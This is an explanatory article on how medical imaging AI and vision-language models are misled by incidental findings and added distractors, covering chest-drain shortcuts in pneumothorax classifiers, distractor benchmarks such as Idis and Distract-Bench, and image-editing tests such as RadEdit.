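# Whether medical imaging AI is thrown off by incidental and irrelevant findings in the same image

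## What counts as irrelevant in a medical image, and how it can change an AI's answer

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, usually to find signs of disease. Most of it is built with machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network until its outputs match doctors' diagnoses for many thousands of images. Hospitals mostly use it to mark, score or describe findings for a clinician, who makes the final reading. Each tool usually covers one abnormality or a fixed list of them, but the images it receives can contain anything a patient happens to have.

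A chest X-ray might show a small pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around the lung), a rib fracture that healed years ago, and a pacemaker. If a hospital runs the image through an AI built to find pneumothorax, the pneumothorax is the target finding. The healed fracture and the pacemaker are incidental findings, meaning real abnormalities or devices that are not the target.

The rib and the pacemaker should not affect the AI's answer about the pneumothorax. It should report the air, put any mark on the air and not on the rib or the pacemaker wire, and give roughly the score it would give for the same chest with neither. If the air were absent but the rib and pacemaker were still there, the answer should be "no pneumothorax". Whether the AI should also mention the rib and pacemaker depends on what the hospital wants it for.

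### Relevance depends on the question

Irrelevant content is anything in the image that should not change the correct answer about the target. It can be something with no medical meaning, such as a fold of skin or a printed letter, but it can also be real disease. The same object can be irrelevant to one question and decisive for another. A healed rib fracture shows that a patient has broken a rib before, but it can mislead an AI that is checking for injuries from a fall this morning. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* (López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial tool at a Madrid hospital and noted that it could not tell old fractures from new ones.

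The pacemaker is a harder case, because putting one in can cause a pneumothorax (air around the lung). The review *Navigating Complications in Cardiac Pacemakers* cites a Danish study of 28,860 patients in which 0.66% developed a pneumothorax that needed a chest tube. A pacemaker fitted this morning is therefore a reason to look harder for a pneumothorax, unlike one fitted ten years ago, but the device itself is not a pneumothorax in either case. Similarly, a chest drain is evidence that a pneumothorax was once present, but it does not show that the air is still there.

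### Three kinds of system

A classifier gives a score for each finding. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, describe the usual method for chest X-rays, in which one network learns to predict a list of yes/no labels that a program has extracted from radiologists' reports. One widely used public collection has fourteen such labels, including pneumothorax and hernia. Training one network for all of them is efficient because features that help with one finding often help with another. The scores don't show where in the image a finding is. Developers can compute a heat map afterwards to show which pixels influenced a score, but Cooke and colleagues cite experiments in which such maps stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised the network's weights.

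A detector draws a box or some other mark on the image. The Madrid tool draws a solid box around a finding it rates positive and a dashed box around a doubtful one. Many products combine marks with scores. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied one that labels ten abnormalities and produces heat maps with a likelihood from 1% to 100%. A more recent example, DeepHealth's Chest XRay, locates lung nodules, pneumothorax and other findings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it by September 2026, according to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026).

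A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and responds in text, such as an answer to a question or a draft of a whole report. Companies are developing products that draft reports for hospitals. Aidoc's would cover more than 100 findings on chest X-rays, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. The company statement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes another that also uses earlier images and the patient's history. Both products have the FDA's breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not a clearance. A system can legitimately use the date of a pacemaker operation if it receives the patient's history, but not if it has only the image.

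### Accuracy figures and what they can hide

Suppose a hospital runs a pneumothorax tool on 1,000 radiographs, with these (invented) results:

| Radiographs | Pneumothorax, flagged | Pneumothorax, missed | No pneumothorax, flagged | No pneumothorax, cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without a pacemaker | 76 | 14 | 54 | 756 |
| With a pacemaker | 4 | 6 | 36 | 54 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |

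Sensitivity is the share of images with the target that the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of images without the target that it clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 85%. Overall accuracy is higher, at 890 of 1,000, or 89%, but it means little because a program that cleared every image would score 90% without ever finding a pneumothorax, while its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

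Most tools compute a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but adds false alarms, so sensitivity and specificity both depend on it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the target scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it (ties count half). Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ho and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.965 for their pneumothorax tool working alone on 125 radiographs, which they had deliberately selected to include difficult cases.

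If a tool outputs only yes or no, its ROC curve has a single corner and its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. This appears to be the case in the Madrid study, where the tool's sensitivity for lung nodules was 33.3%, its specificity 99.6% and its AUC 0.665. That AUC looks only mediocre, even though the tool missed two in three nodules.

The pacemaker row shows how an overall figure can hide poor performance in a small group. Among patients with pacemakers, the invented tool has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 60%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. The overall figure is still 85% because these patients are only a tenth of the total. The row would not prove that pacemakers caused the errors, since people with pacemakers tend to be older and sicker, and their images may be harder to read for other reasons. Establishing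 the cause would require pairs of images that differ only in the pacemaker.

### Four ways to go wrong

The simplest failure is that the AI mistakes something else for its target. Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, ran a Samsung nodule detector on 5,722 chest radiographs that family doctors in Sheffield had requested in 2020 and 2021. The software caught 60.9% of the cancers and raised 943 false alarms, so about one alarm in eighteen was a cancer. About 70% of the false alarms involved normal anatomy, such as the end of the first rib. Others marked a pacemaker, an old rib fracture and a breast implant. Maiter and colleagues suspect the cause was the training data, which included normal chests and cancerous nodules but no other disease. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a separate comparison of AI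 with radiologists, the AI mistook catheter material and port needles for nodules, which radiologists seldom do.

Rib edges, air-filled cavities in the lung called bullae, stomach gas, tubes and skin folds can all look like a pneumothorax, according to Ho and colleagues. A skin fold can resemble the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, but the review *Spontaneous Pneumothorax* explains that radiologists can tell them apart because lung markings continue beyond a fold. AI can also perform well on images with skin folds. In an earlier test cited by Ho and colleagues, an AI's AUC was 0.964 on these images, only slightly below the 0.982 it reached on images without them.

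#### Shortcuts

In a second kind of failure, the model takes a shortcut by using other content in the image that is associated with the target in the training data, instead of the target itself. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Standard tests don't reveal them because developers usually make the test set by holding back a random part of their data, so any coincidence that links the other content to the target in training also links them in the test.

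Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* describes how researchers at the New Hampshire health system trained networks on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether a patient abstained from beer or from refried beans. The X-rays came from a large arthritis study and contain no such information. The networks still reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

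*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, an earlier paper by the same group (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), suggests how. The group trained a network to identify the clinical centre that took a knee X-ray, with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients differed considerably between centres. Suppose that 60% of patients at one centre abstain from beer, and 30% at another of the same size. A network could then predict who abstains with 65% accuracy from the centre alone, without using anything about the knee, compared with at most 55% if it gave every patient the same answer. Training reinforces any feature that lowers the error, and the labels don't restrict the network to features of bone and cartilage.

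The team tried to remove the cues, such as the make of the X-ray machine, with little success, because the networks picked up others. The researchers also caution that a model's ability to learn a cue does not show that a model trained for another task uses it. The knee study shows that models learn shortcuts easily, but a particular pneumothorax tool has to be tested to find out whether it relies on one, such as chest drains.

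*Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) proposes one such test, cutting the target out of the image. A pancreatic cancer classifier ought to fail when the pancreas is removed from the scans. If it still separates patients with cancer from those without, it must be using something else.

#### Missed targets and missing findings

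Other content in the image can also draw the answer or the mark away from the target, which then goes unreported. Human readers similarly tend to miss a second abnormality after finding one, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. In one Sheffield image, the software marked the pacemaker and missed a cancerous nodule near the root of the left lung. The image doesn't show that the pacemaker caused the miss. The software missed more than a third of the cancers overall, and it could put several marks on one image, so marking the pacemaker did not prevent it from also marking the nodule.

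That image also shows why the position of a mark matters. The yes/no output alone would count as a success, because it was positive and the patient had cancer. Maiter and colleagues checked the location and counted a misplaced mark as a miss.

Finally, the AI may get the target right but leave out an incidental finding that mattered. The Madrid tool covers only five findings. Among the 784 emergency patients, 16% had abnormalities of the mediastinum (the space between the lungs, which holds the heart), about 20% had surgical material in the chest and about 20% had other lung findings, none of which the tool covers. Each of these groups was larger than the group with any one of the five targets. Much of this was not urgent, but a widened upper mediastinum can point to a torn aorta. The Sheffield software missed 22 cancers that a radiologist could see in the image. Nearly two thirds of them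 were masses, which are lesions larger than 30 mm, and the developers had trained the software on nodules, which are smaller.

### Robustness against completeness

Lookalikes, shortcuts and diverted answers are failures of robustness, in which something that should have no bearing on the target makes the answer about it wrong. Leaving out an incidental finding is a failure of completeness, and it can happen even when the answer about the target is completely correct. The distinction matters because fixing one failure can make another worse.

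The obvious way to address incompleteness is to train one model on many findings, but diseases tend to occur together, so the model can learn new shortcuts. Cooke and colleagues tested this with RoentMod, a program that edits a chosen disease into a real chest X-ray. They added one disease at a time to normal radiographs and ran four public models on the originals and the edited versions. Adding a single disease also changed the scores for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for hernia. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Radiologists often saw an enlarged heart in the edited images when RoentMod hadn't been asked to add one, so some of the rise in heart-related scores was probably correct, but this doesn't explain the change in hernia scores well.

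Cooke and colleagues then trained a new classifier on a mixture of real and edited images. It relied much less on these shortcuts and was generally more accurate than a comparable model trained on the same real images alone. But each edited image had only one disease added, and the new model tended to underpredict a finding when another was present, so it could miss a disease in a patient who has two. They suggest adding several diseases to the same image or recalibrating the model during training.

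## Everyday photographs with extra objects added

Pairs of images that differ in only one object are easier to make from everyday photographs than from radiographs. An image editor can add a birdcage to a picture of a car, and anyone can check that the car is still there. This is an answer-preserving edit because the correct answer stays the same. The birdcage is a distractor, irrelevant content that an experimenter adds or selects to see whether the model's answer changes.

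The most controlled collection of such pairs is Idis, short for "images with distractors". Bae, Ok and colleagues built it at POSTECH, a South Korean university, and present it in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025). They used it to test reasoning VLMs, which write out intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer.

### Building the Idis images

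Bae and colleagues started with 4,050 photographs from ImageNet-9, a collection with nine broad classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, other carnivores, insects, musical instruments, primates and fish. Each photograph shows one prominent object with little else around it. They made twelve edited versions of each photograph, adding one, two, three or four objects of each of three types:

- Aligned objects usually go with the class in the photograph, such as a birdcage next to a bird.
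- Conflicting objects go with a different class, such as a birdcage next to a vehicle.
- Irrelevant objects have no strong link to any of the nine classes. There were four of them: an umbrella, a clock, a TV and a suitcase.

The same birdcage can be aligned in one photograph and conflicting in another. If it does more harm next to a vehicle than next to a bird, the reason can't simply be that birdcages are eye-catching.

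Bae and colleagues used an image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to blend the objects into the photographs, with instructions not to change or cover the main object. Pasting in cut-out objects had worked badly because the models' output sometimes included remarks that the image might be a composite. People then inspected the generated images and rejected those in which the main object had disappeared, an added object covered it, the generator had drawn the wrong thing, or lettering revealed the class. Of the 48,600 edited images, 367 (0.76%) had to be regenerated.

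The originals are 224 pixels wide and the edited versions 1,024. In a separate experiment, Bae and colleagues found that one of their models was less accurate on low-resolution images, so comparing the edited versions with the originals may understate the harm from the first added object. Comparisons between one object and four, or between aligned and conflicting objects, don't have this problem.

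### Accuracy falls, but the reasoning gets no longer

Bae and colleagues tested four models: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Intern-S1-mini and R1-OneVision-7B-RL. All four are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models had to choose which of the nine classes best described the main object. Each model answered every question five times so that the researchers could compare its shorter and longer responses to the same image.

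Accuracy fell in all four models as the number of objects rose. Conflicting objects lowered it the most, and aligned objects lowered it little or not at all. The length of the reasoning hardly changed. Qwen3 wrote an average of 397 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one added object and 361 with four, while its responses to a single image varied by about 122 tokens from one attempt to the next. In contrast, earlier work cited by Bae and colleagues found that irrelevant text makes text-only models reason for longer and get more answers wrong.

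A model that takes shortcuts would produce this difference between aligned and conflicting objects. If it treats a birdcage as evidence of a bird, it will be right whenever there is a bird in the picture, so only conflicting objects reveal the shortcut.

The size of the added objects also affected accuracy. For a smaller set of images, Bae and colleagues pasted in cut-outs again so they could control the objects' size. Going from small objects to large ones lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in the least affected model (GLM, from 96.3% to 94.7%) and by 4.6 in the most affected (R1-OneVision, from 92.9% to 88.3%). All four models were still right about most images.

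Some of the errors may come from ambiguity about which object the question refers to. For example, Qwen3 correctly classified a photograph of a ray as a fish. After the editor added a tyre, the model misidentified the ray as a sea slug, described the tyre as more prominent, and chose "vehicle". Misidentifying the ray is clearly a mistake, but whether a large tyre has become the "main object" is partly a matter of opinion. A question that names its target, such as "is there a pneumothorax?", avoids this ambiguity.

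#### Mathematics problems and added text

Idis also has a mathematics part, based on 3,152 problems with diagrams from a benchmark called MathVerse. The researchers left each diagram unchanged and added extra figures in a blank area to its right. For a problem about a circle, an aligned figure was another circle, a conflicting one was a different shape such as a quadrilateral, and an irrelevant one was a table of data. This time the irrelevant figures hurt performance most, and adding more than one made little further difference. Bae and colleagues suggest that a table confuses the models more than another shape would because it is so unusual next to a geometry diagram. The ranking of the three types depends on the task, so a test that used only the type expected to be worst could miss the one that does the most harm.

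Words inside the image had much the same effect as added objects. Class names printed on a photograph, or handwritten formulas next to a diagram, lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer. Irrelevant sentences in the typed question did lengthen it. Qwen3's traces on the mathematics problems averaged 2,558 words with one such sentence and 3,181 with four. The added sentences came up in nearly every trace, whereas an added figure came up in only about a quarter. Radiographs also carry printed letters and often come with text, so both sources of distraction matter in medical imaging too.

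### What the models write about the extra objects

To find out how the added objects led to wrong answers, Bae and colleagues had another language model pick out every phrase in the traces that described something visible, such as "long tail" or "tire". The model assigned each phrase to one of the nine classes or to "other". The distractor share is the fraction of these phrases that describe the added objects. A trace with six phrases about the fish and two about the tyre has a distractor share of 2/8, or 25%.

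Adding objects left the total number of phrases about the same but raised the share about distractors. With conflicting objects added, Qwen3's accuracy was above 97% on traces where this share was below 20%, and near zero where it was above 50%. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell to zero once the share passed 40%.

These figures are less surprising than they look, because a high distractor share could be a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause. The rules for picking out phrases also count class names, so a trace containing the conclusion "this is a vehicle" has a higher distractor share for that reason alone. A model could also reach the answer "vehicle" early and then write about the tyre to justify it.

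Bae and colleagues tested this by blocking parts of the model's attention, the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier words to produce the next one. They let the model finish its trace, then had it give only the final answer while they blocked attention from the answer to certain phrases in the trace. Accuracy improved when they blocked the phrases about the added objects and fell when they blocked those about the main object, so the final answer does depend on what is in the trace.

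The experiment doesn't explain why the model wrote about the tyre. If the blocked phrases included class names, part of the improvement may also have come from hiding a wrong conclusion the model had already written. Bae and colleagues point out that blocking direct attention doesn't remove information that has already spread to other words. For the same reason, a trace that never mentions an added object is weak evidence that the object had no influence.

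### Three other tests

#### Distract-Bench

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added deliberately misleading content to images. The images in their benchmark, Distract-Bench, come mostly from mathematics and university-level exam questions. The additions are accurate but don't help answer the question. For example, in a question about choosing the right group of cats, a red oval labelled "Five Cats" surrounds a wrong option that does contain five cats. GPT-5.5 wrote the editing instructions from examples people had designed, and an image generator carried them out. People then checked every image and kept 506 of the initial 800.

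All ten models did worse on the edited images. The smallest drop was 1.2 percentage points, for the standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B, and the largest was 12.8, for the reasoning model OpenVLThinker. GPT-4o lost 7.5 points and GPT-5 lost 3.6. GPT-5 mentioned the added content in 53% of its wrong answers but only 9% of its correct ones, which fits the pattern in Idis. A few of the 506 images are medical, but the results combine all subjects.

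#### I-ScienceQA

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, added unrelated pictures and text to school science questions to create I-ScienceQA, a benchmark of 8,100 items. According to an earlier version of the paper, *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions* (2025), the extra picture usually stood beside the original. Only 100 items had something painted into the scene itself, such as a sitting pet. Placing a picture beside the original is a much weaker intervention than the one in Idis, because the model can separate the two pictures by position alone.

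The effects were correspondingly small. Among the 15 models with scores before and after a second picture was placed next to the first, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 6.6. GPT-4o lost 2.1 points. Irrelevant text generally reduced accuracy more, by up to 9 points when it was the only hint.

Three models improved by more than 6 points, which is odd because an unrelated picture can't contain the answer to a science question. Combining two pictures changes the size and layout of the image, and this may have helped for reasons unrelated to distraction. If so, the small losses in other models are also hard to interpret. Some models, including the robust InternVL2 family, had trained on the original questions, which further complicates the results. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs of real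 scenes, adding an unrelated picture lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 10 points and LLaVA's by almost 9.

#### ConfusedTourist

The largest effects come from flags. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026) took pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments and added a flag or landmark from another country, such as a Brazilian flag next to a plate of adobo. They either pasted a small picture of the flag or landmark into a corner or had an image generator redraw the whole scene to include it. The model had to name the item and its country of origin. Pasting lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on average, and redrawing lowered it by 17.3. Flags lowered it more than landmarks did.

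In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, GPT-5, on a high reasoning setting, named the right country for 66.7% of the unedited pictures. This fell to 49.8% with a pasted flag from a nearby country and to 37.9% with a redrawn scene. When it was wrong about a picture with a pasted flag, it named the flag's country 76% of the time if that country was nearby, and 33% of the time if it was far away. Neighbouring countries have similar dishes, so a model might confuse them even without a flag, but this doesn't explain why it named distant countries.

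The 17-point figure probably overstates the effect of the flags and landmarks, because a generator that redraws a scene may also alter the dish. Irawan and colleagues rated 130 of the generated images for how natural they looked, but not for whether the dish was still recognisable, and they had no redrawn scenes without foreign content for comparison. The pasted images are more reliable evidence because they leave the original picture intact apart from a small insert.

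A flag may also be relevant. A dish photographed next to a Brazilian flag often is Brazilian, so Brazil is a reasonable guess if the model doesn't recognise the food. Guessing Brazil because of the flag is a mistake when the dish itself shows otherwise.

#### Comparing the four

| Test | What the researchers added | Models | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idis (Bae and colleagues) | One to four objects, worked into a photograph | 4 small open-weight reasoning models | Falls with each added object; large pasted objects cost 1.6 to 4.6 points more than small ones |
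| Distract-Bench (Sun and colleagues) | True but misleading labels and marks | 10, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Loss of 1.2 to 12.8 points |
| I-ScienceQA (Liu and colleagues) | An unrelated picture, usually beside the original | 15 with scores before and after, including GPT-4o | From a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 6.6 |
| ConfusedTourist (Irawan and colleagues) | A foreign flag, a landmark or both | 14 model settings, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average loss of 8.4 points (pasted) or 17.3 (redrawn) |

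The effect sizes aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty. Still, the most harmful content usually suggested a particular wrong answer, as a flag or a conflicting object does, while an unrelated picture off to one side mostly had little effect. The main exception is the tables in the mathematics part of Idis.

The amount of irrelevant content alone can be enough to cause errors, at least in older models. In *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks*, Sharma, Saxon and Wang (2024) introduced a test called LoCoVQA, which surrounds a target image with up to 35 others. The accuracy of the nine models they tried often fell by about the same amount each time the number of images doubled. Those models, which included GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are now obsolete.

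#### Does more reasoning help?

Sun and colleagues compared six models that reason step by step with standard models from the same families, and all six reasoning models lost more accuracy from the distractors in Distract-Bench. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, while the five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. When the researchers degraded the same images with noise or blur instead, the reasoning models did not consistently lose more accuracy than the standard ones. Bae and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model, was less accurate on Idis with a high reasoning budget than with a low one.

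GPT-5, by contrast, was less affected by the flags when it reasoned more. With a pasted flag from a nearby country, it lost 28 points on its minimal reasoning setting and 17 on its high one. Irawan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning brought no significant benefit across the models they tested. Training a small open model to reason may have quite different effects from letting GPT-5 think for longer, so it seems unwise to assume that reasoning would either help or hurt an untested product.

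### Telling the model to ignore the extras

The simplest remedy is to add instructions to the prompt. Bae and colleagues told the models to identify the main object first, reason only from its visible features, and not infer its class from things around it. Accuracy on Idis rose by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

They tried a similar instruction on Waterbirds, a standard test of whether a model can tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each bird appears against water or land, and in the conflicting images the background doesn't match the bird. On these images the instruction raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.0 points. Over all images the gain was only 0.1 to 1.0 points, partly because two of the four models got slightly worse when the background matched the bird. A matching background helps a model, so this drop would be expected if the instruction makes models rely less on the background.

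Most of the problem remained even with the instruction. Intern-S1-mini was right about 92.4% of the birds on matching backgrounds and 58.7% of those on conflicting ones. GLM had the smallest gap, at about 8 points.

Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they told models to ignore irrelevant information. The instruction raised the smallest Qwen2-VL model's accuracy from 63.3% to 73.8% on questions with an added picture. The picture hadn't lowered this model's accuracy to begin with, so the instruction must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model answer more carefully. A larger Qwen2-VL model lost almost 2 points with the same kind of instruction. Testing such a prompt on the unedited images as well would show whether it reduces distraction or just changes accuracy in general.

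Training on distracting examples gave larger gains. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on part of I-ScienceQA, the model's accuracy on held-out questions with an added picture rose from 51.5% to 64.6%. Some of this gain may again be general improvement, because the model was also being trained on school science questions.

### From photographs to radiographs

Some direct evidence suggests that a model can be more distractible on medical images than on photographs. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models multiple-choice questions about images, then added a caption that didn't contain the answer. They measured the flip rate, here the share of answers that were right from the image alone and became wrong with the caption. It averaged 6.8% on photographs and 10.5% on radiology images. Five of the seven models had higher flip rates on radiology images,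 including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 12.7% compared with 4.6% on photographs.

The distractor here was text, so the result doesn't show that an extra object would also do more harm on a radiograph. Zhou and colleagues found that models change their answers more often on the kinds of image they are less accurate on, which may explain the difference. Lucky guesses could also contribute, because a model that can't read an image will still pick the right one of four options a quarter of the time, and a distractor can easily change a guess.

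The main lesson for medical imaging is to test models on images that show a chest drain or a pneumothorax but not both. A model that mistakes the drain for the disease will still be right about a patient who has both, just as a model that mistakes a birdcage for a bird will be right about a photograph that shows both.

Telling a model to concentrate on the main object makes sense for Idis photographs, which have an obvious one, but not for chest radiographs, which don't. The heart and ribs take up far more of a radiograph than a small pneumothorax, and a pacemaker is often larger than the finding that matters. Bigger distractors did more harm in Idis, even though the target was usually large. This is a reason to expect more trouble on radiographs, but the Idis results can't be used to estimate how much. A radiology prompt would have to name the finding and where to look for it, and the small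 gains from prompting on photographs are no evidence about how well that would work.

Findings on a radiograph also overlap, because an X-ray passes through the whole chest and shows ribs, vessels, tubes and disease on top of one another in one flat image. The people who checked Idis removed every picture in which an added object covered the main one, which ensured that a wrong answer couldn't be due to a hidden target. On a radiograph, a device may obscure part of the lung, so a model could miss a pneumothorax because the device hid it, because the device distracted the model, or both.

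Finally, every Idis photograph contains one of the nine classes, and the model has to choose one, so it can never answer that none is present. In most hospital images the target is absent, and a common failure is a false alarm on something else, as when the Sheffield nodule detector marked a pacemaker. Idis can't measure this kind of error. Testing for it requires medical images without the target and a radiologist to confirm that editing them hasn't changed the diagnosis.

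## Chest drains mistaken for collapsed lungs

A chest drain is a tube inserted between the ribs to let out air or fluid that has collected around the lung. It is a common treatment for pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so many radiographs show both. The drain appears as two thin parallel white lines and is usually easy to see, whereas a small pneumothorax may show only as a faint line near the edge of the lung. A classifier trained on the labels "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" can therefore lower its error by learning to recognise drains.

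This shortcut is particularly bad because doctors usually insert the drain after finding the pneumothorax. The patients an AI could help most are those whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet, and they have no drain.

### The early evidence

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 radiographs with labels that a program had extracted from reports. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without drains. The dataset's labels didn't record drains, so the radiologist labeled them in the test images. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its overall AUC of 0.87 closely matched the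 published figure for this type of classifier.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. One label covers several distinct but unmarked subgroups, and the model does much worse on some of them. It can happen without a shortcut. A hip fracture classifier in the same study caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

The researchers also had a program look for subgroups by sorting the pneumothorax images into clusters based on the network's internal features. Only 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays, so it can miss a problem.

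In 2020, a Munich group found the same weakness in two classifiers, which they tested on 6,434 radiographs of patients lying on their backs (Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues, *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*). The better classifier, CheXNet, had an AUC of 0.765 for pneumothorax on one side of the chest. Its AUC rose to 0.875 when the group compared images showing both a large pneumothorax and a drain with images showing neither. When they compared images showing only a pneumothorax with images showing only a drain, the classifiers could no longer separate patients who had the disease from those who didn't.

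### Why the averages looked acceptable

The group's next study, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, used 3,062 radiographs from the same hospital. Leaving out 83 patients with air on both sides, they were divided as follows:

| | With a drain | Without a drain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax on one side | 507 | 170 |
| No pneumothorax | 293 | 2,009 |

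A program that ignored the lungs and reported a pneumothorax whenever there was a drain would be right about 507 of the 677 images with a pneumothorax and 2,009 of the 2,302 without one, for a sensitivity of 74.9% and a specificity of 87.3%. Its AUC would be 0.81, higher than that of any of the established classifiers in the study, which had trained on public data and reached at most 0.778.

The shortcut gives wrong answers only for the 170 patients with an untreated pneumothorax and the 293 with a drain but no pneumothorax, who make up 16% of the images. In the 2019 test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the untreated ones had little effect on the overall AUC.

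Size did not make pneumothoraces with drains easier to see in Munich, where about 28% of them were more than 2 cm wide, compared with 32% of those without drains. Errors in the reference diagnosis are harder to rule out. Some patients with a drain may still have had a little air that the radiologists couldn't see, in which case a few of the apparent false alarms were correct.

### Training with outlines

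Rueckel and colleagues addressed the problem by showing the network where the pneumothorax is. A yes/no label applies to the whole image, so a network can predict it from the drain. In their method, experts outline the pocket of air in the training images and the network has to mark it too, so marking the drain instead counts as an error. The experts don't need to know which shortcuts to guard against, so the researchers expect the method to help with unknown ones too.

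One study compared two prototypes with similar designs. The first was trained on 112,120 images, with outlines for 47% of the pneumothoraces in them. The second was trained on only 75,067 images, but with outlines for all of the pneumothoraces.

| AUC for pneumothorax on one side | First prototype | Second prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

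The gap between patients with and without drains shrank from 0.166 to 0.061, and for pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm it was no longer statistically significant. The gap persisted for the smallest pneumothoraces. Many of these had been too small to outline, so the second prototype's training data included few of them.

Besides the outlines, the second prototype differed in training on images from several hospitals, including a few from the one that supplied the test images, and in using no positive labels extracted from reports. The first prototype had outlines for nearly half its cases but still scored below 0.778, the best result without outlines. Either partial outlining isn't enough, or better training images account for some of the improvement.

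### Removing the pneumothorax but not the drain

Comparing different patients can't fully isolate the effect of the drain. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead edited radiographs that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, removing only the pneumothorax. The correct answer changes to "no pneumothorax", but a classifier that relies on the drain will still label the image as positive.

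RadEdit uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise, guided by a text description. Pérez-García and colleagues trained the model on 487,680 chest radiographs from three public collections. Each description was either the summary from the radiologist's report or a list of findings.

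To edit a radiograph, RadEdit works as follows:

1. It makes a series of increasingly noisy copies of the radiograph and records what is needed to get from each copy back to the previous one. Following this record exactly would reproduce the original.
2. It starts from the noisiest copy and removes the noise again in steps, now with the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard description of a normal chest radiograph.
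3. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. Inside the edit mask, which covers the pneumothorax, RadEdit uses *unprompted + 15 × (prompted − unprompted)*. The factor of 15 pushes this region strongly towards a normal appearance. Everywhere else it uses the unprompted prediction, so the surroundings can adjust slightly to match.
4. Before the next step, it resets everything inside the keep mask, which covers the drain, to the recorded copy with the same amount of noise. This undoes any change to the drain.

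The masks came from CANDID-PTX, a collection of radiographs with outlines of pneumothoraces and drains. The outlines often left out the edges, so the researchers widened them a little.

#### Why one mask or a prompt isn't enough

The diffusion model was also trained on hospital images, so it associates drains with pneumothorax. An earlier editor, LANCE, uses only a prompt. When Pérez-García and colleagues used it to remove a pneumothorax, it could remove the drain too, which makes the edited image useless for this test. LANCE also reduced the contrast, and in one image it left the drain mostly in place but turned the pneumothorax into something like a wire.

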